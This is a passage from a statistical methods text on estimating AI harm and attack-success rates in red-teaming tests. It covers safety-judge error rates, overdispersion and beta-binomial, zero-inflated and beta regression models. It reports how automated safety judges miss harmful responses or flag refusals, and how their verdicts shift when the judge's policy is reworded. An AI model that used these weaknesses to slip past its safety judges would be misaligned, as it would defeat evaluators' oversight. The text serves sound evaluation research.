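The measured mean harm rate depends only on the judge's average error rates, but the measured per-prompt rates also depend on which prompts the errors affect. Suppose 100 prompts all have a true harm rate of 1%, and two judges both have a sensitivity of 90% and an overall specificity of 97%. One judge wrongly flags 3% of the harmless responses to every prompt. The other wrongly flags every harmless response to three of the prompts and none to the rest.

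| Quantity | Truth | False alarms spread evenly | False alarms on three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rate | 1% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Standard deviation between prompts | 0 | 0 | 17 points |
| Prompts with a rate above 10% | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Highest rate | 1% | 3.9% | 99.9% |
| ASR@20 | 18% | 55% | 19% |

With the second judge, the data look like data from a model with three very dangerous prompts. More attempts would only make the three rates look more certain. The Rogan-Gladen correction with the overall error rates would not help either, since it would turn 99.9% into 111%. Conversely, a prompt looks perfectly safe if the judge always passes its harmful responses.

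False alarms inflate ASR@N more when they are spread evenly across requests, because each attempt is another chance of a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would count about 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 attempts each, even if no response was harmful.

Their test of undisguised requests to Llama 2-7B may show the same effect. ASR@100 was 100% by the refusal-phrase check, 80% by a fine-tuned classifier, and 50% by the Qwen3 judge, which grades responses and counts scores above 0.5 as successes. An informal manual review put it at about 42%. With one response per request, the refusal-phrase check had found no successes. A false-alarm rate of 3% per response would be enough to flag 95% of the requests within 100 attempts. But the 42% is weak evidence because it rests on one author's subjective judgement. Without reference labels for individual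 responses, nobody can calculate the judges' sensitivity or specificity.

### Measured errors of safety judges

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, did collect such labels. They first reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They then ran eight judges from this literature on the same responses from Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B to the 520 requests of AdvBench. For one attack, GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters to the request, the first author labelled all 1,040 responses and found 48 successes. The sensitivity and specificity below are calculated from the paper's counts of missed successes and false alarms.

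| Judge | Observed ASR (human labels: 4.6%) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmful verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase check | 6.5% | 85% | 97.3% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.3% | 94% | 98.0% | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 3.2% | 56% | 99.4% | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 27% | 95.5% | 22% |
| GPT-4o, yes-or-no verdict with written criteria | 4.5% | 81% | 99.2% | 83% |

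OpenAI Moderation comes within a point of the human rate even though it misses 35 of the 48 successes, because its 45 false alarms roughly offset the misses. Its errors also cluster by type of request. It flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human labels did not count as successes, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes on Llama 3, and 14 of the 16 were answers to misinformation requests such as fake news. This clustering makes it likely that a judge repeats its mistake on every attempt, but the test cannot show this directly because it had only one response per request from each model. The sensitivities are rough, since they rest on 48 successes and one person's criterion.

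*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines 6,642 labelled responses to 100 HarmBench requests, from four models under five attacks. An automated judge had flagged all of them as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than guessing. Their accuracy differed greatly between requests, and on several requests they agreed almost unanimously with one another but not with the human labels, so a panel of judges would not remove such errors. But the sample exaggerates how often judges err in an ordinary test, because it leaves out the plain refusals that they classify easily. In the data of Wan and colleagues, all eight judges classified 918 of the 1,040 responses as harmless.

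A judge's verdict can also depend on how its instructions are worded. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested four small models as judges of agent trajectories, which are records of an AI agent's actions. They reworded the safety policy, and three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept its meaning. They also gave each judge the original prompt three times at a temperature of 0 to measure how often its verdict changed without a rewrite. Verdicts differed between these identical runs in 0.7% to 6.8% of comparisons.

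Rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed 1.1% to 7.6% of verdicts beyond this noise, and the smallest change, for GPT-5.4-mini, was not statistically significant. The abstract cites the 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts that changed when the exceptions were moved to the front of the policy, but the detailed results include a larger change of 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash after a change of sentence structure. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, so the judges responded to the policy's meaning.

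Weng and colleagues found that between 18% and 43% of all verdict changes were on clear cases under equivalent rewrites of the judge's policy. The share was 31% for a larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is less worrying because its verdicts changed no more often after a rewrite than between identical runs. Different judges also changed their verdicts on largely different trajectories, so which cases look dangerous depends partly on the judge and the wording of its policy.

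### A human-labelled subsample

The remedy is to have people label some of the responses, spread over as many prompts as possible. Suppose again that false alarms affect every response to 3% of prompts. Labelling 100 harmless responses to each of ten prompts would estimate the specificity with a standard error of 5.4 points. Labelling one harmless response to each of 1,000 prompts would take the same number of labels and reduce the standard error to 0.5 points.

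The sample should include responses that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes only flagged responses, so it can correct an ASR for false alarms but not for missed harm. With labels from both groups, the analyst can estimate the true rate without the Rogan-Gladen formula:

π = θ × (harmful share of flagged responses) + (1 − θ) × (harmful share of passed responses)

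In the 1% example, the estimate is 0.0387 × 90/387 + 0.9613 × 10/9,613, or 0.9% + 0.1%. The estimate cannot be negative. It requires labels for a random sample of responses from each group. The harmful share of each group depends on the true harm rate, so shares measured on one model do not carry over to another.

To find prompts whose responses the judge consistently misjudges, a person could read one flagged and one passed response per prompt, or at most 200 responses for 100 prompts. This would catch prompts where the judge is wrong on every response but often miss those where it is wrong on a fifth of them. Measuring the judge's errors accurately for every prompt would take nearly as many human labels as there are attempts, so the judge would save little work.

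Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 percentage points wide for an overall rate when the observed rate is 30%, the sensitivity 90% and the specificity 70%. That interval is far too wide for estimating a harm rate of 1%, which requires at least 1,000 harmless responses in the validation sample, according to the table above.

A judge's false positive rate should be calculated over the harmless responses, and its false negative rate over the harmful ones. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6% for its judge, based on 270 responses labelled by two experts. Both figures appear to be shares of all 270 responses. If so, the reported precision of 94.4% implies that the judge wrongly flagged about 10 of 76 harmless responses, so its specificity was about 87%, not the 96.3%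 that a false positive rate of 3.7% would suggest.

Comparing models can require even more labeling, because each model may need its own labels. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid for a new set of responses if the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is harmful. The HarmBench classifier did not meet this condition in Wan and colleagues' data, where it detected 17 of 22 successful attacks on Llama 2 but only 10 of 26 on Llama 3. Correcting both models' success rates with the classifier's pooled error rates gives 6.9% for Llama 2 and 2.4% for Llama 3, while the human labels give 4.2% and 5.0%.

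Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in tests of factual knowledge, where sharing one validation sample between two models produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign. In his simulations, a method called PPI++ was more stable when the judge was poor. It starts from the human-labelled rate in the sample and adjusts it according to the difference between the judge's rates on the whole test and on the sample. PPI++ generally requires labels for each model's own responses, so comparing two models requires two labelled samples.

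## Modelling counts of harmful responses

Once the judge has ruled on every response, each prompt has a count k of harmful verdicts out of n attempts. The simplest regression for such counts is binomial logistic regression. It assumes that k follows the binomial distribution and that the prompt's features fix its harm rate:

logit(θ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is a prompt feature, such as length or a 0-or-1 indicator for a topic. The coefficients β are fitted by maximum likelihood, which sets them to the values that make the observed counts most probable. Raising x₁ by one unit multiplies the odds of a harmful response by e^β₁. The model assumes that prompts with the same features have the same θ, which is usually false.

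Binomial regression can make a meaningless difference look significant. Suppose an analyst tests whether even-numbered prompts are more dangerous than odd-numbered ones, although the numbering is arbitrary. The even-numbered prompts drew 21 harmful responses in 100 attempts and the odd-numbered ones drew 9 in 100. The regression gives a coefficient of 0.99 with a standard error of 0.43, so the estimated odds are 2.7 times as high for even-numbered prompts, with a p-value of 0.02. Nearly all of the difference comes from prompt 10, but the regression treats its 20 attempts as 20 independent pieces of evidence.

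### The Pearson check

The Pearson statistic compares the spread of the counts with the spread that the binomial model allows:

X² = sum over prompts of (k − nθ̂)² / (nθ̂(1 − θ̂))

Here θ̂ is the fitted harm rate. If the model is right, X² should be close to its degrees of freedom, the number of prompts minus the number of coefficients. *A comparison of observation-level random effect and Beta-Binomial models for modelling overdispersion* (Harrison, 2015) divides X² by its degrees of freedom and takes a ratio above 1 as a sign of overdispersion.

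For the invented test with no features, θ̂ is 15% for every prompt, the expected count is 3 and the binomial variance is 2.55. The squared deviations add up to 274, so X² is 274/2.55 = 107.5 on 9 degrees of freedom, a ratio of about 12 to 1. Under the binomial model, X² would exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time. That cut-off is approximate when expected counts are as low as 3, and an analyst can replace it by simulating many datasets from the fitted model, but 107.5 is so large that the simulation would still reject the binomial model.

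The ratio depends on the number of attempts as well as on the prompts. If θ has mean m across prompts, the count has variance

nm(1 − m) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike two attempts on the same prompt are. It is 0 if all prompts share one harm rate and 1 if every prompt always or never draws harm. *Focused median bias reduction* (2026) uses this formula for insect damage in batches of carrots. Setting the last factor to 11.9 with n = 20 gives ρ = 10.9/19, or about 0.58. With 100 attempts on each prompt, the same ρ would produce a ratio of 58, so analysts comparing two tests should compare ρ. The twelve beta distributions that Feng and colleagues fitted to real attacks imply values from 0.06 to 0.63.

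The check fails with one attempt per prompt, because single attempts contain no information about ρ. In a model without features, X² then equals the number of prompts regardless of the data.

A high ratio can have several causes, and the ratio alone cannot distinguish them. Harrison lists unmeasured features, missing interactions between features and clustering in the data as possible causes. Analysts should therefore repeat the check after adding features, since a good feature may remove much of the excess.

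### Quasi-binomial regression

The quickest remedy is to keep the binomial estimates and multiply every standard error by the square root of the Pearson ratio. This assumes that

variance of k = φnθ(1 − θ)

with the same factor φ for all prompts. Without features, the standard error of the invented test's mean rises from 2.5 to 8.7 points, the figure that the differences between prompts gave directly. In the even-number regression, the ratio is 93.3/8 = 11.7, the standard error of the coefficient rises from 0.43 to 1.46, and the p-value goes from 0.02 to about 0.5. The spurious finding disappears.

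The single factor is also the method's weakness, as Harrison points out, because it assumes that all standard errors are too small by the same proportion. By the variance formula above, this assumption fails if some prompts had 5 attempts and others 100, because their factors would differ widely even with the same ρ. Quasi-binomial regression also has no distribution for θ, so it can't estimate ASR@N or the share of prompts above a threshold, and it gives no improved estimate for a single prompt.

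### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model supplies the missing distribution. Each prompt's θ is a draw from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and k is then a binomial count. Since nobody observes θ, the probability of a count is an average over all its possible values:

P(k) = ∫ C(n, k) θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) × θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1) / B(a, b) dθ

B(a, b) is the beta function, the constant that makes the beta density integrate to 1. Collecting the powers leaves θ^(a + k − 1) (1 − θ)^(b + n − k − 1), another beta density without its constant, so the integral is B(a + k, b + n − k) and

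P(k) = C(n, k) × B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b)

The likelihood is the product of P(k) over the prompts. In this model, ρ = 1/(a + b + 1), which links the beta parameters to the Pearson check.

For regression, analysts write the model in terms of the mean m = a/(a + b) and ρ, and relate the mean to features through logit(m) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + …. The dispersion can also depend on features. *Modeling microbial abundances and dysbiosis with beta-binomial regression* (2019) models the dispersion with a separate logit formula and tests separately whether a feature changes the mean, the dispersion or both. *Modeling Bounded Count Environmental Data Using a Contaminated Beta-Binomial Regression Model* (2025) warns that a constant dispersion is inappropriate when features influence it.

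Two topics, like two models, can have the same mean harm rate but very different spreads across prompts. A regression with one ρ for both topics would then misestimate ASR@N for each.

The assumption that harm rates follow a beta distribution across prompts can fail. A beta distribution cannot have, for example, one cluster of prompts near 2% and another near 60% with few in between. Feng and colleagues tested the beta shape on their twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. Nine passed, one was marginal and two failed, one clearly (p < 0.001). They link the failures to borderline p-values or to too many requests with rates near 0 or 1. These results are rough because each combines the p-values of two tests on the same data, using a method that assumes the tests are independent.

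### A normal deviation for each prompt

The other way to model the spread is to add a random deviation ε to each prompt's logit:

logit(θ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + ε, with ε normal, mean 0 and variance σ²

Ecologists call ε an observation-level random effect, and the model is also known as logistic-normal. The likelihood has no closed form, so software integrates over ε numerically. The model assumes that harm rates are normally distributed on the logit scale after accounting for the features. It combines easily with models that include deviations for topics or raters.

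Harrison compared the two models on simulated counts of hatched eggs, which have the same structure as harmful responses out of n attempts. Each animal had five eggs, and the logit of the hatching rate rose by 0.6 for each unit of food. He generated the extra spread either from a beta distribution or from normal noise on the logit scale, then fitted both models to both kinds of data. With strong overdispersion, the average slope estimates over 1,000 simulated datasets were as follows.

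| Source of the extra spread | Estimate from the normal-deviation model | Estimate from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| Beta distribution | 2.2 | 0.62 |
| Normal noise on the logit scale | 0.61 | 0.30 |

The two columns come from slightly different designs (three populations of 67 animals and ten of 20), but Harrison's other simulations show the same pattern. Each model recovers the slope from data simulated under its own assumptions but not from data simulated under the other's. For the normal-deviation model on beta data, raising the number of populations from 3 to 20 only narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

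The beta-binomial slope of 0.30, which Harrison calls an underestimate, is roughly right for the average rate over many prompts. In the normal-deviation model, β₁ is the change in the logit for a single prompt with a given ε. In the beta-binomial model, it is the change in the logit of the average rate, and averaging over widely scattered prompts flattens the curve. A standard approximation divides the first slope by √(1 + 0.346σ²) to get the second. With Harrison's σ of 3, this gives 0.6/2.03 = 0.30, the value in the table.

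The 2.2 is a more serious error because it would make a modest feature look very powerful. The beta distribution in that simulation had a + b = 0.5, which puts most rates close to 0 or 1. These rates are extremely far apart on the logit scale, and fitting a normal distribution wide enough to cover them probably inflates the slope. The bias was already visible at a + b = 1, and the invented test has a similar a + b, about 0.7 or 1.3 depending on the fitting method.

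Harrison advises fitting both models and distrusting the normal-deviation model if the slopes disagree. The slopes would differ somewhat even if both models fitted well, so it is fairer to compare the average harm rates that each model predicts for prompts with and without the feature.

### Fitting the invented test

The Pearson check already gives a method-of-moments fit, which chooses parameters that match the observed mean and variance. With m = 0.15 and ρ = 0.58, a + b = 1/ρ − 1 = 0.74, so a = 0.11 and b = 0.63. Maximum likelihood gives a = 0.19 and b = 1.06, with a mean of 15.4% and ρ = 0.44.

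The estimates differ because the method of moments uses squared deviations, and prompt 10 alone contributes 196 of the total of 274. Without prompt 10, the moment estimate of ρ would fall from 0.58 to 0.22. Maximum likelihood uses the whole pattern of counts and is less sensitive to one extreme prompt. With only ten prompts, neither method estimates ρ precisely, and an approximate 95% interval from the likelihood runs from 0.2 to 0.7. Maximum likelihood estimates of ρ are also biased in small samples, and *Focused median bias reduction* compares several corrections.

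The fitted distribution gives better estimates for single prompts. It serves as the prior in the updating rule that Kher and colleagues use, with parameters estimated from the data instead of fixed in advance. The estimate for a prompt is the posterior mean:

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

This estimate is a weighted average of the observed share and the overall mean, with weight n/(a + b + n) on the observed share. Statisticians call the pull towards the mean shrinkage.

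| Harmful responses out of 20 | Observed share | Estimate, moments | Estimate, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 5% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 15% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 8 | 40% | 39.1% | 38.6% |
| 17 | 85% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The pull toward the average is weak because the prompts differ so much that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. With the maximum likelihood fit, a prompt's own data have a weight of 94% after 20 attempts. After five attempts the weight would be 80%, and a prompt with no harmful responses would have an estimated harm rate of 3.1%. If the prompts had been much more alike, with a = 15 and b = 85, the weight after 20 attempts would be one sixth, and a prompt with no harmful responses would have an estimated rate of 12.5%.

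The choice of prior matters most for prompts 1 to 5. The fixed prior a = b = 0.5 gives an estimate of 2.4%, the maximum likelihood fit 0.9% and the moment fit 0.5%, a fivefold range from the same 20 refusals. The distribution behind the 0.9% estimate is very skewed, with half of its probability below 0.09%. The formula also treats a and b as known, so it understates the uncertainty when they are estimated from only ten prompts.

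Shrinking every prompt's estimated harm rate towards the overall mean assumes that nothing known in advance distinguishes the prompts. If a feature does distinguish them, the analyst should shrink each estimate towards the mean that a regression on that feature predicts. Otherwise, a dangerous kind of prompt with few attempts would look safer than it is, because harmless kinds make up most of the test.

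### Why the observed shares cannot replace the counts

A tempting shortcut is to calculate k/n for each prompt and fit a beta distribution to the results as though they were the true harm rates. Feng and colleagues call this the two-stage fit and argue that it gives overconfident estimates when n is small. The log-likelihood of this fit contains the term

(a − 1) × sum of ln(k/n)

and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. With a below 1, a single prompt without harmful responses makes the likelihood infinite, so there is nothing to maximise. Analysts often replace the zeros with a small number, but the answer then depends on that number. In the invented test, replacing each zero with 0.025 gives a = 0.48, and replacing it with 0.0001 gives a = 0.18.

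A two-stage fit by moments avoids the logarithm but counts sampling noise as real differences between prompts. The size of this error is easy to calculate for the parameters Feng and colleagues used in a simulation, a = 0.4 and b = 4, which imply a mean harm rate of 9%.

| Attempts per prompt | Prompts expected to draw no harm | Value of a if the shares are treated as exact (true value 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
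| 5 | 71% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 59% | 0.25 |
| 50 | 34% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 11% | 0.40 |

Underestimating *a* exaggerates the number of prompts with harm rates near zero. It also distorts forecasts of ASR@N for large N, because *a* controls how fast ASR@N rises with more attempts.

The researchers simulated 159 prompts, as many as in the test set they used, and varied the number of attempts per prompt, n. They fitted the beta-binomial model to the counts each time. The estimates were scattered at n = 5, much closer to the truth at n = 10, and almost as good at n = 50 as at n = 1,000. The simulation shows that the beta-binomial fit works with modest n, but the researchers did not run the two-stage fit in it, so the case against that shortcut rests on the argument above.

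A further simulation compared ways of dividing 10,000 attempts among prompts to estimate a and b. The estimate of a was most stable with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 prompts, and the estimate of b with about 5 on each of 2,000. Making a single attempt per prompt, the best plan for estimating the mean harm rate, would not work for estimating a and b.

Real data gave weaker support. With about 800 attempts in total, the average error in predicted ASR@N was 3.5 points for 40 requests with 20 attempts each, 3.0 points for 80 requests with 10 each, and 3.4 points for 159 requests with 5 each. With about 8,000 attempts, the errors were all between 2.1 and 2.3 points. (The paper gives both budgets as ten times larger, which does not match its own numbers of requests and attempts.) The number of attempts per request therefore hardly mattered within this range.

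### Prompts that can never draw harm

The beta distribution gives every prompt a harm rate above zero, so under the beta-binomial model every prompt eventually produces a harmful response and ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows. In practice, a harm rate can be exactly zero, for example because a filter outside the model blocks the request every time, or because the sampling software discards all unlikely tokens, including any that would start a harmful answer. A prompt that produced no harmful responses in n attempts may still have a harm rate above zero.

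The zero-inflated beta-binomial model allows for both kinds. A share w of prompts has θ = 0, and the rest follow the beta-binomial model:

P(0) = w + (1 − w) × P_BB(0)

P(k) = (1 − w) × P_BB(k) for k above 0

P_BB is the beta-binomial probability. Feng and colleagues propose this kind of extension for "unbreakable" requests, which makes ASR@N level off at 1 − w. The normal-deviation model is not a substitute for this extension. Harrison's simulations in *Using observation-level random effects to model overdispersion in count data* (2014) showed that the added deviations reduced bias when the extra spread came from random noise or clustering, but not when it came from excess zeros. The simulated counts had no fixed upper limit, unlike counts out of n.

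In the invented test, five prompts had no harmful response, and the ordinary beta-binomial fit already predicts 5.2 such prompts. Adding w does not improve the likelihood, but the data do not rule out a large w either. A model with w = 0.36, a = 0.5 and b = 1.2 predicts exactly five zeros, and its log-likelihood is only 0.5 lower. A drop of up to 1.9 would leave w inside its 95% interval.

The first model implies that each of prompts 1 to 5 can be broken, while the second gives each a 72% chance of being unbreakable. ASR@1000 is 75% under the first model and 62% under the second.

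Twenty attempts per prompt cannot separate the two models, because a prompt with θ = 0 and a prompt with θ = 0.0001 both produce 20 refusals almost every time. The counts above zero do constrain the beta distribution, and the analyst can use it to calculate how many zeros to expect, but that calculation assumes the beta shape holds at harm rates too low for the test to measure. Even 1,000 attempts on each of the ten prompts would not be enough, because the expected number of prompts that still had no harmful responses would be 2.5 under the first model and 3.8 under the second.

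The judge's false alarms blur the picture further, since they can give a harmful verdict to a prompt that can never draw harm.

### All-or-nothing results in repeated runs

Refusals can be even more polarised than the invented counts. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four models to answer a claim with a rhetorical fallacy, such as attacking the speaker instead of the argument. He combined 80 claims with 15 prompt templates and ran each of the 1,200 resulting prompts five times per model at a temperature of 1. The outcome is whether the model refused. Responses that weren't refusals were not necessarily harmful, since the models often labelled the fallacy as an example.

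| Refusals out of 5 runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44.1% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 48.4% |
| Expected if every prompt had GPT-5.5's average refusal rate, 52.8% | 2.3% | 13.1% | 29.3% | 32.8% | 18.3% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 gave mixed results on only 7.5% of prompts, and its counts imply an intraclass correlation of 0.93. Claude Opus 4.7 was less consistent. It refused 39.6% of prompts in all five runs but had an average refusal rate of 47.3%, so at least 9.6% of its prompts had mixed results.

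The 15 template averages account for about 99% of the variance between GPT-5.5's prompts, while the choice of claim made little difference. For example, the model refused every request that named a fallacy and began by mentioning a political campaign, but none that asked for an example to help students recognise manipulation. A binomial regression with no features would show very large overdispersion in these data, and adding the template as a feature would remove most of it.

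## Regression for graded harm scores and proportions

The count models need the number of harmful responses k and the number of attempts n for every prompt, and some evaluations do not provide both. A judge may grade each response from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 5, instead of labeling it harmful or harmless. A paper may report success rates without the number of attempts. In these cases, the outcome y is a number between two fixed limits.

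An analyst who has k and n should still model the counts, normally with beta-binomial regression, because a share of 0% looks the same after 5 attempts as after 500. *Two-Part Models for Fractional Responses Defined as Ratios of Integers* uses the known n in a binomial model and also gives a version that allows for overdispersion.

Ignoring n, the number of attempts per prompt, can be justified. Papke and Wooldridge (1996), in *Econometric Methods for Fractional Response Variables*, note that it keeps the computation simple and, under their assumptions, need not reduce precision. Cribari-Neto and Zeileis (2010), in *Beta Regression in R*, accept treating the proportion of successes as continuous if the number of trials is large. With harm rates, even 1,000 attempts per prompt may be too few, because some prompts would still have an observed rate of zero.

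### Why a straight line fails near the limits

Ordinary least squares fits a straight line to y, so a feature shifts the predicted score by the same number of points on every prompt. That cannot hold near 0% or 100%. Adding 5 points to a harm score of 40% is a modest change, but adding 5 points to a score of 1% multiplies it by six. A downward-sloping line also predicts negative scores if extended far enough.

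Papke and Wooldridge compared a straight-line model with a curved one on data from 401(k) plans, American workplace pensions in which the employer may match what the employee saves. The outcome was the share of eligible employees who took part. In the straight-line model, each extra 10 cents of matching per dollar raised participation by 1.6 percentage points. In the curved model, the first 10 cents raised it by 2.9 points, and an extra 10 cents near full matching raised it by about 1.2 points. A test for missing curvature rejected the straight-line model but not the curved one.

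Least squares also assumes that scores have the same spread everywhere. Scores near 0 have little room to vary and scores in the middle have much more, so its standard errors can be wrong. In the pension data, correcting for this barely changed the standard errors, so the curvature was the more serious problem there.

An older remedy is to take the logit of each score and fit the line to the logits. Cribari-Neto and Zeileis object that the coefficients then describe the mean of the logits, not the mean of y. Suppose two prompts have rates of 1% and 50%. Their mean is 25.5%, but averaging the logits and converting back gives 9%. The method also fails when a score is exactly zero, because the logit is undefined there.

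### Beta regression

Ferrari and Cribari-Neto (2004), in *Beta Regression for Modelling Rates and Proportions*, proposed a regression in which y itself follows a beta distribution. (In the beta-binomial model, it is the unobserved θ that does.) Instead of a and b, the model uses the mean μ = a/(a + b) and the precision φ = a + b:

logit(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

variance of y = μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ)

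The variance shrinks automatically as μ approaches 0 or 1. With φ = 4, scores have a standard deviation of 22 points around a mean of 50%, 16 points around a mean of 15%, and 6 points around a mean of 2%. As in logistic regression, e^β₁ is an odds ratio, here for the mean score. The logit is one possible link function, the curve that connects μ to the features. Cribari-Neto and Zeileis also list the probit and the complementary log-log, among others, and suggest choosing the one that fits best. For means of a few per cent, the logit and the complementary log-log are almost the same.

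The precision can have an equation of its own:

ln(φ) = γ₀ + γ₁z₁ + …

Smithson and Verkuilen, in *A better lemon squeezer* (2006), fitted the mean and the dispersion with separate sets of predictors, and *Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes* (2025) uses the same log-linear form for φ. A negative γ₁ means that the feature spreads the scores more widely, even if it doesn't change their mean.

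For one score, the log-likelihood contains these terms:

(μφ − 1) ln(y) + ((1 − μ)φ − 1) ln(1 − y)

The fit therefore depends on the scores only through their logarithms. A score of 0.001 counts as much lower than a score of 0.01, although the difference hardly affects the mean, and a score of exactly 0 makes the expression infinite.

### Fractional logit

Papke and Wooldridge avoid the logarithm of y. Their model has the same equation for the mean, logit(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + …, but it chooses the coefficients that maximise the sum over all prompts of

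y ln(μ) + (1 − y) ln(1 − μ)

This is the log-likelihood of an ordinary yes-or-no outcome, with a fraction in place of the 0 or 1. When y is 0, the expression is ln(1 − μ), so exact zeros and ones need no special treatment. About 40% of the pension plans had full participation, and these stayed in the data unaltered.

A fraction is not a yes-or-no outcome, so the Bernoulli expression is not its true likelihood. Papke and Wooldridge rely on a general result that, whatever the distribution of y, the estimates still converge on the right coefficients as the sample grows if the equation for the mean is right. Beta regression estimates may not converge on the right coefficients if y does not follow a beta distribution, even when the equation for the mean is right.

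The standard errors need correcting because fractions usually vary less than yes-or-no outcomes. In the pension data, the uncorrected errors would have been more than twice the correct size. Papke and Wooldridge instead calculate standard errors from the observed residuals, a method that remains valid if the variance has an unexpected form.

Fractional logit is robust in this way but models only the mean, so, like quasi-binomial regression, it cannot estimate the share of prompts above a threshold.

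### Exact zeros and ones

Harm data are full of exact zeros, because judges usually give a plain refusal the lowest score. The most popular way to keep them in a beta regression is a formula that Smithson and Verkuilen recommended, often called the squeeze:

y′ = (y(N − 1) + 0.5)/N

The formula, where N is the number of observations, moves every score slightly towards 0.5 and turns a zero into 0.5/N. A zero becomes 0.05 (logit −2.9) in a sample of 10 and 0.0005 (logit −7.6) in a sample of 1,000. Because beta regression works with logarithms, the sample size can change the coefficients even if the scores have the same distribution.

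Kubinec (2022), in *Ordered Beta Regression*, reanalysed an index of voting rights in Europe. The squeeze turned the index's zeros into 0.0000082, an extreme logit of −11.7, and the estimated effects differed considerably from those of models that handle zeros directly. The squeezed model also had the smallest uncertainty of the models with a beta distribution, which Kubinec attributes to poor fit rather than better information.

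Ospina and Ferrari (2011), in *A general class of zero-or-one inflated beta regression models*, model scores at one limit, either 0 or 1, separately from the rest. In the version for zeros, the score is exactly 0 with probability α and otherwise follows a beta distribution with mean μ and precision φ, so the overall mean is (1 − α)μ. Each of α, μ and φ has its own equation. The likelihood splits into two independent parts, so an analyst can fit a logistic regression for whether the score is 0 and a beta regression to the nonzero scores. A later extension covers both limits, with separate equations for each.

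The inflated model suits an evaluator who thinks of refusal as a different kind of event from a partly harmful answer and wants to know both how often the tested model fails to refuse and how harmful its answers are in those cases. It is less suitable for published shares, because α would then depend on the number of attempts.

Kubinec's ordered beta regression instead assumes a single underlying scale. Each prompt has one value, η = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, and two cut points, k₁ and k₂, decide how likely the extremes are. With g as the inverse of the logit:

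P(y = 0) = 1 − g(η − k₁)

P(y = 1) = g(η − k₂)

Scores between 0 and 1 follow a beta distribution with mean g(η). A feature that raises η therefore makes zeros rarer, ones more common and the scores in between higher on average, through one coefficient. With k₁ = −1 and k₂ = 3, for example, moving η from −1 to 0 lowers the share of zeros from 50% to 27% and raises the overall mean from 15% to 39%. The model suits the question of whether a feature makes responses more harmful overall, if a refusal is the lowest point on the same harm scale.

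In the voting data, the inflated model estimated that both zero suffrage and full suffrage became more likely as countries grew richer. Ordered beta regression, which cannot produce that pattern, estimated that wealth moved countries up the whole scale. Kubinec finds the second result easier to believe for an index of one concept. *Extended-support beta regression for [0, 1] responses* (2024) offers another single-scale model, in which a beta distribution extends beyond 0 and 1, and values below 0 count as exact 0s and values above 1 as exact 1s.

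Kubinec also simulated 10,000 datasets with between 100 and 4,000 observations each. Beta regression gave intervals that contained the true effect less than half the time, whether he squeezed the zeros and ones or dropped them. Intervals from least squares and fractional logit contained it about 10 percentage points less often than those from ordered beta regression, while the inflated model came close to ordered beta regression. But he generated the data from ordered beta regression, which favours that model. His Bayesian version of fractional logit also appears to lack the corrected standard errors that Papke and Wooldridge consider essential. The failure of the squeeze is the most trustworthy result because it follows from the arithmetic of the squeeze itself.

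### A worked example with one feature

This example uses invented data, separate from the ten-prompt test. A model responds once to each of 20 harmful requests, and a judge scores each response from 0 to 1. Ten requests ask for an opinion piece, which the model usually writes in a hedged form. The other ten ask for practical instructions, which the model either refuses to give or supplies in detail.

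| Request type | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion piece | 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Instructions | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.30 |

The feature x is 1 for instructions and 0 for opinion pieces. Fractional logit gives β₀ = −1.39 and β₁ = 0.54, an odds ratio of 1.7. The predicted mean score is g(−1.39) = 20% for opinion pieces and g(−1.39 + 0.54) = 30% for instructions, a difference of 10 percentage points. With one yes-or-no feature, fractional logit and least squares always reproduce the group means. Their predictions would differ with a continuous feature such as prompt length.

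The squeeze turns the zeros into 0.025. Beta regression with a single precision then gives β₀ = −0.91 and β₁ = −0.12, so the estimated harm of instructions is 2.5 points lower than that of opinion pieces. If a test of 1,000 requests produced the same scores in the same proportions, fractional logit would give the same 10 points, but beta regression on the squeezed scores would give β₁ = −0.64, or −11.3 points.

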